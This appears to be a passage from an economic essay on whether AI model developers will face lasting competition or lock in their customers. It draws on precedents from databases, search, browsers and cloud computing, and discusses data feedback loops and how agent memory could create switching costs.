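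Sofi compares this to Microsoft's treatment of PC makers. Microsoft licensed its MS-DOS operating system to all of them, they undercut one another, and Microsoft kept the profit. Something similar has happened in databases, where Amazon now earns more than any company that only makes them. The database precedent therefore offers more hope that independent companies will survive than that they will keep much of the money.

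### Search, social media and cloud computing

Search and social media are the precedents that most worry regulators. Both began with many competitors and heavy losses and ended with one or two dominant companies, so the present rivalry between model developers is weak evidence of how their market will end up. Stucke and Ezrachi note that Google still dominates search despite the billions Microsoft has invested in Bing.

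Asoni and colleagues examine three causes of dominance in those markets and find each of them weaker in AI:

- Social networks become more valuable as a person's friends join. Most people use a chatbot alone, so they gain little directly from its other users.
- Each search teaches the search engine which results people prefer. A long conversation with a model is harder to learn from automatically.
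- Search and social media are free, so a newcomer can't undercut them. Models cost money to run and the better ones usually cost more, which lets a newcomer compete on price.

They warn that the first two could return if companies build models into platforms that connect buyers with sellers or train them on private data about users. Two of these three conclusions also hold for databases, which have prices and few direct network effects.

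A business can also lose without any of these mechanisms. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta recall in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that Netscape sold a web browser until Microsoft gave its own away and closed off the cheapest ways of reaching customers. Netscape had no stored data to keep its users from switching. An AI assistant sold separately from office software is vulnerable in much the same way, although the models that run it cost far more to give away than a browser.

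Cloud computing is the least reassuring comparison. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 63% of the world market in mid-2025, according to Küsters and Kullas, and the shares Sofi gives a year later (28%, 21% and 14%) also total 63%. Demand grew quickly throughout, but newcomers did not take the market from the leaders.

Model developers resemble cloud companies in how much capital they need. Microsoft's capital spending reached $37.5 billion in one quarter by early 2026. At that rate, the proceeds of Anthropic's public offering would have lasted about seven months. Their customers behave less alike. Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch each year, while a tenth of the businesses on Ramp that paid OpenAI dropped it within three months. High costs may therefore keep the number of leading developers small without protecting any particular one.

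### Does data from customers protect the leader?

Andrei Hagiu, an economist at Boston University, distinguishes between across-user and within-user learning in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (2024). In across-user learning, a developer uses each customer's conversations to improve its model for everybody, so the largest developer gets the most data and can pull ahead. In within-user learning, an assistant learns only about the customer it works for, which gives a large developer no advantage over a small one but makes it harder for that customer to leave.

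Learning across users is harder when the users are businesses, because companies don't want their secrets to help competitors. Developers therefore offer them versions that keep their data separate. A customer that forbids training on its data also weakens the leader's feedback loop.

Competitors can also often find other data. Hagiu argues that buying data is easier than attracting a rival's users, and that public data and open-weight models make it hard to build a position that competitors can't challenge. Hagiu and Wright conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that data usually creates weaker network effects, and less lock-in, than a telephone network or marketplace.

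Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, takes the opposite view, using Google's search monopoly as the main example. Radsch argues that power comes less from owning existing data than from controlling who generates and receives future data. A competitor that buys an archive of old searches still won't receive next year's clicks. This is a good objection for consumer products, but it is less convincing for business APIs, where Google has lost ground despite all its data.

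*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) shows with a formal model that how much protection data provides also depends on how soon the data stops being useful. Suppose an assistant saves a company $100,000 in its first month and $1,000 more in each later month. After a year, it saves $112,000 a month. An identical assistant from a rival would have to start learning from the beginning, so it would save the company only $100,000 in its first month.

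If each assistant stops improving after its first year, the new one catches up in 12 months. The company loses $12,000 in the first month after the move and $1,000 less each month after that, for a total of $78,000. If both keep improving at the same rate, the new one never catches up, and the company loses $12,000 a month for as long as it uses it. The old supplier could then charge almost $12,000 a month more than the rival and keep the customer.

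### Could agents' memory make models more like databases?

Most requests a business sends to a model today do not make it harder to send the next one to a different model. Agents that run for months could change that. An agent that handles invoices might learn that one supplier often bills twice, that a certain manager approves exceptions, and that last year's tax codes contain errors. Staff and other software would come to rely on its decisions, as they rely on records in a database. A company that replaced the agent after two years might have to rediscover hundreds of such details.

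In 2024, Hagiu expected customised models to lock businesses in. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) predicts that lock-in is most likely in products close to the user, including agent systems, rather than in the chips and cloud services that regulators have watched most closely.

Whether memory protects the model developer depends on where it is stored. Watson describes software that decides what an agent should remember and writes it to a database the customer owns. Such software can also save money. Sending a model 26,000 tokens of history costs about 8 cents at $3 per million tokens, or $78,000 for a million requests. Memori, which makes one of these products, reports that its software cuts this cost by 95%, while the share of questions answered correctly falls from 87.5% to 82%. Nobody else has replicated these figures, and a bank might not accept the lower accuracy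 however much money it saved.

Customers who kept a model's memory in their own database could change models freely, but they would depend more on the database or the cloud company that hosts it. Watson says a standard way of moving memory between competing models would disprove his case for buying separate memory software. Such a standard would also greatly reduce the risk of developers locking customers in, provided the new model could use the old model's notes well.

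Memory inside the model would be much harder to move. If a closed model learned from each customer by changing its own parameters, the customer might have no file of lessons to export. Nadella conceded that competition would be over if a single model were used almost everywhere and learned continuously from all that work, but he doubted that this would happen in every industry and country at once. Such a model would combine both kinds of learning Hagiu describes, and neither the database precedent nor today's separation of business data would then be much of a guide.

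If memory is making models more like databases, developers' revenue should show it. When a clearly better model appears, one can compare its share of the work done by new agents with its share of the work done by agents that have run for a year or more. If it wins most of the new work while the older agents mostly keep their existing models, the market has started to behave like the database market. On OpenRouter, older models still lose share even within existing applications, which suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

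Companies might keep old agents because they work well, so an experiment would be more convincing. A company could give a rival's agent all the records it can export and measure how long the new agent takes to match the old one. If agents with two years of history take much longer to replace than agents with two months, even when the models are equally good, memory is creating lock-in.
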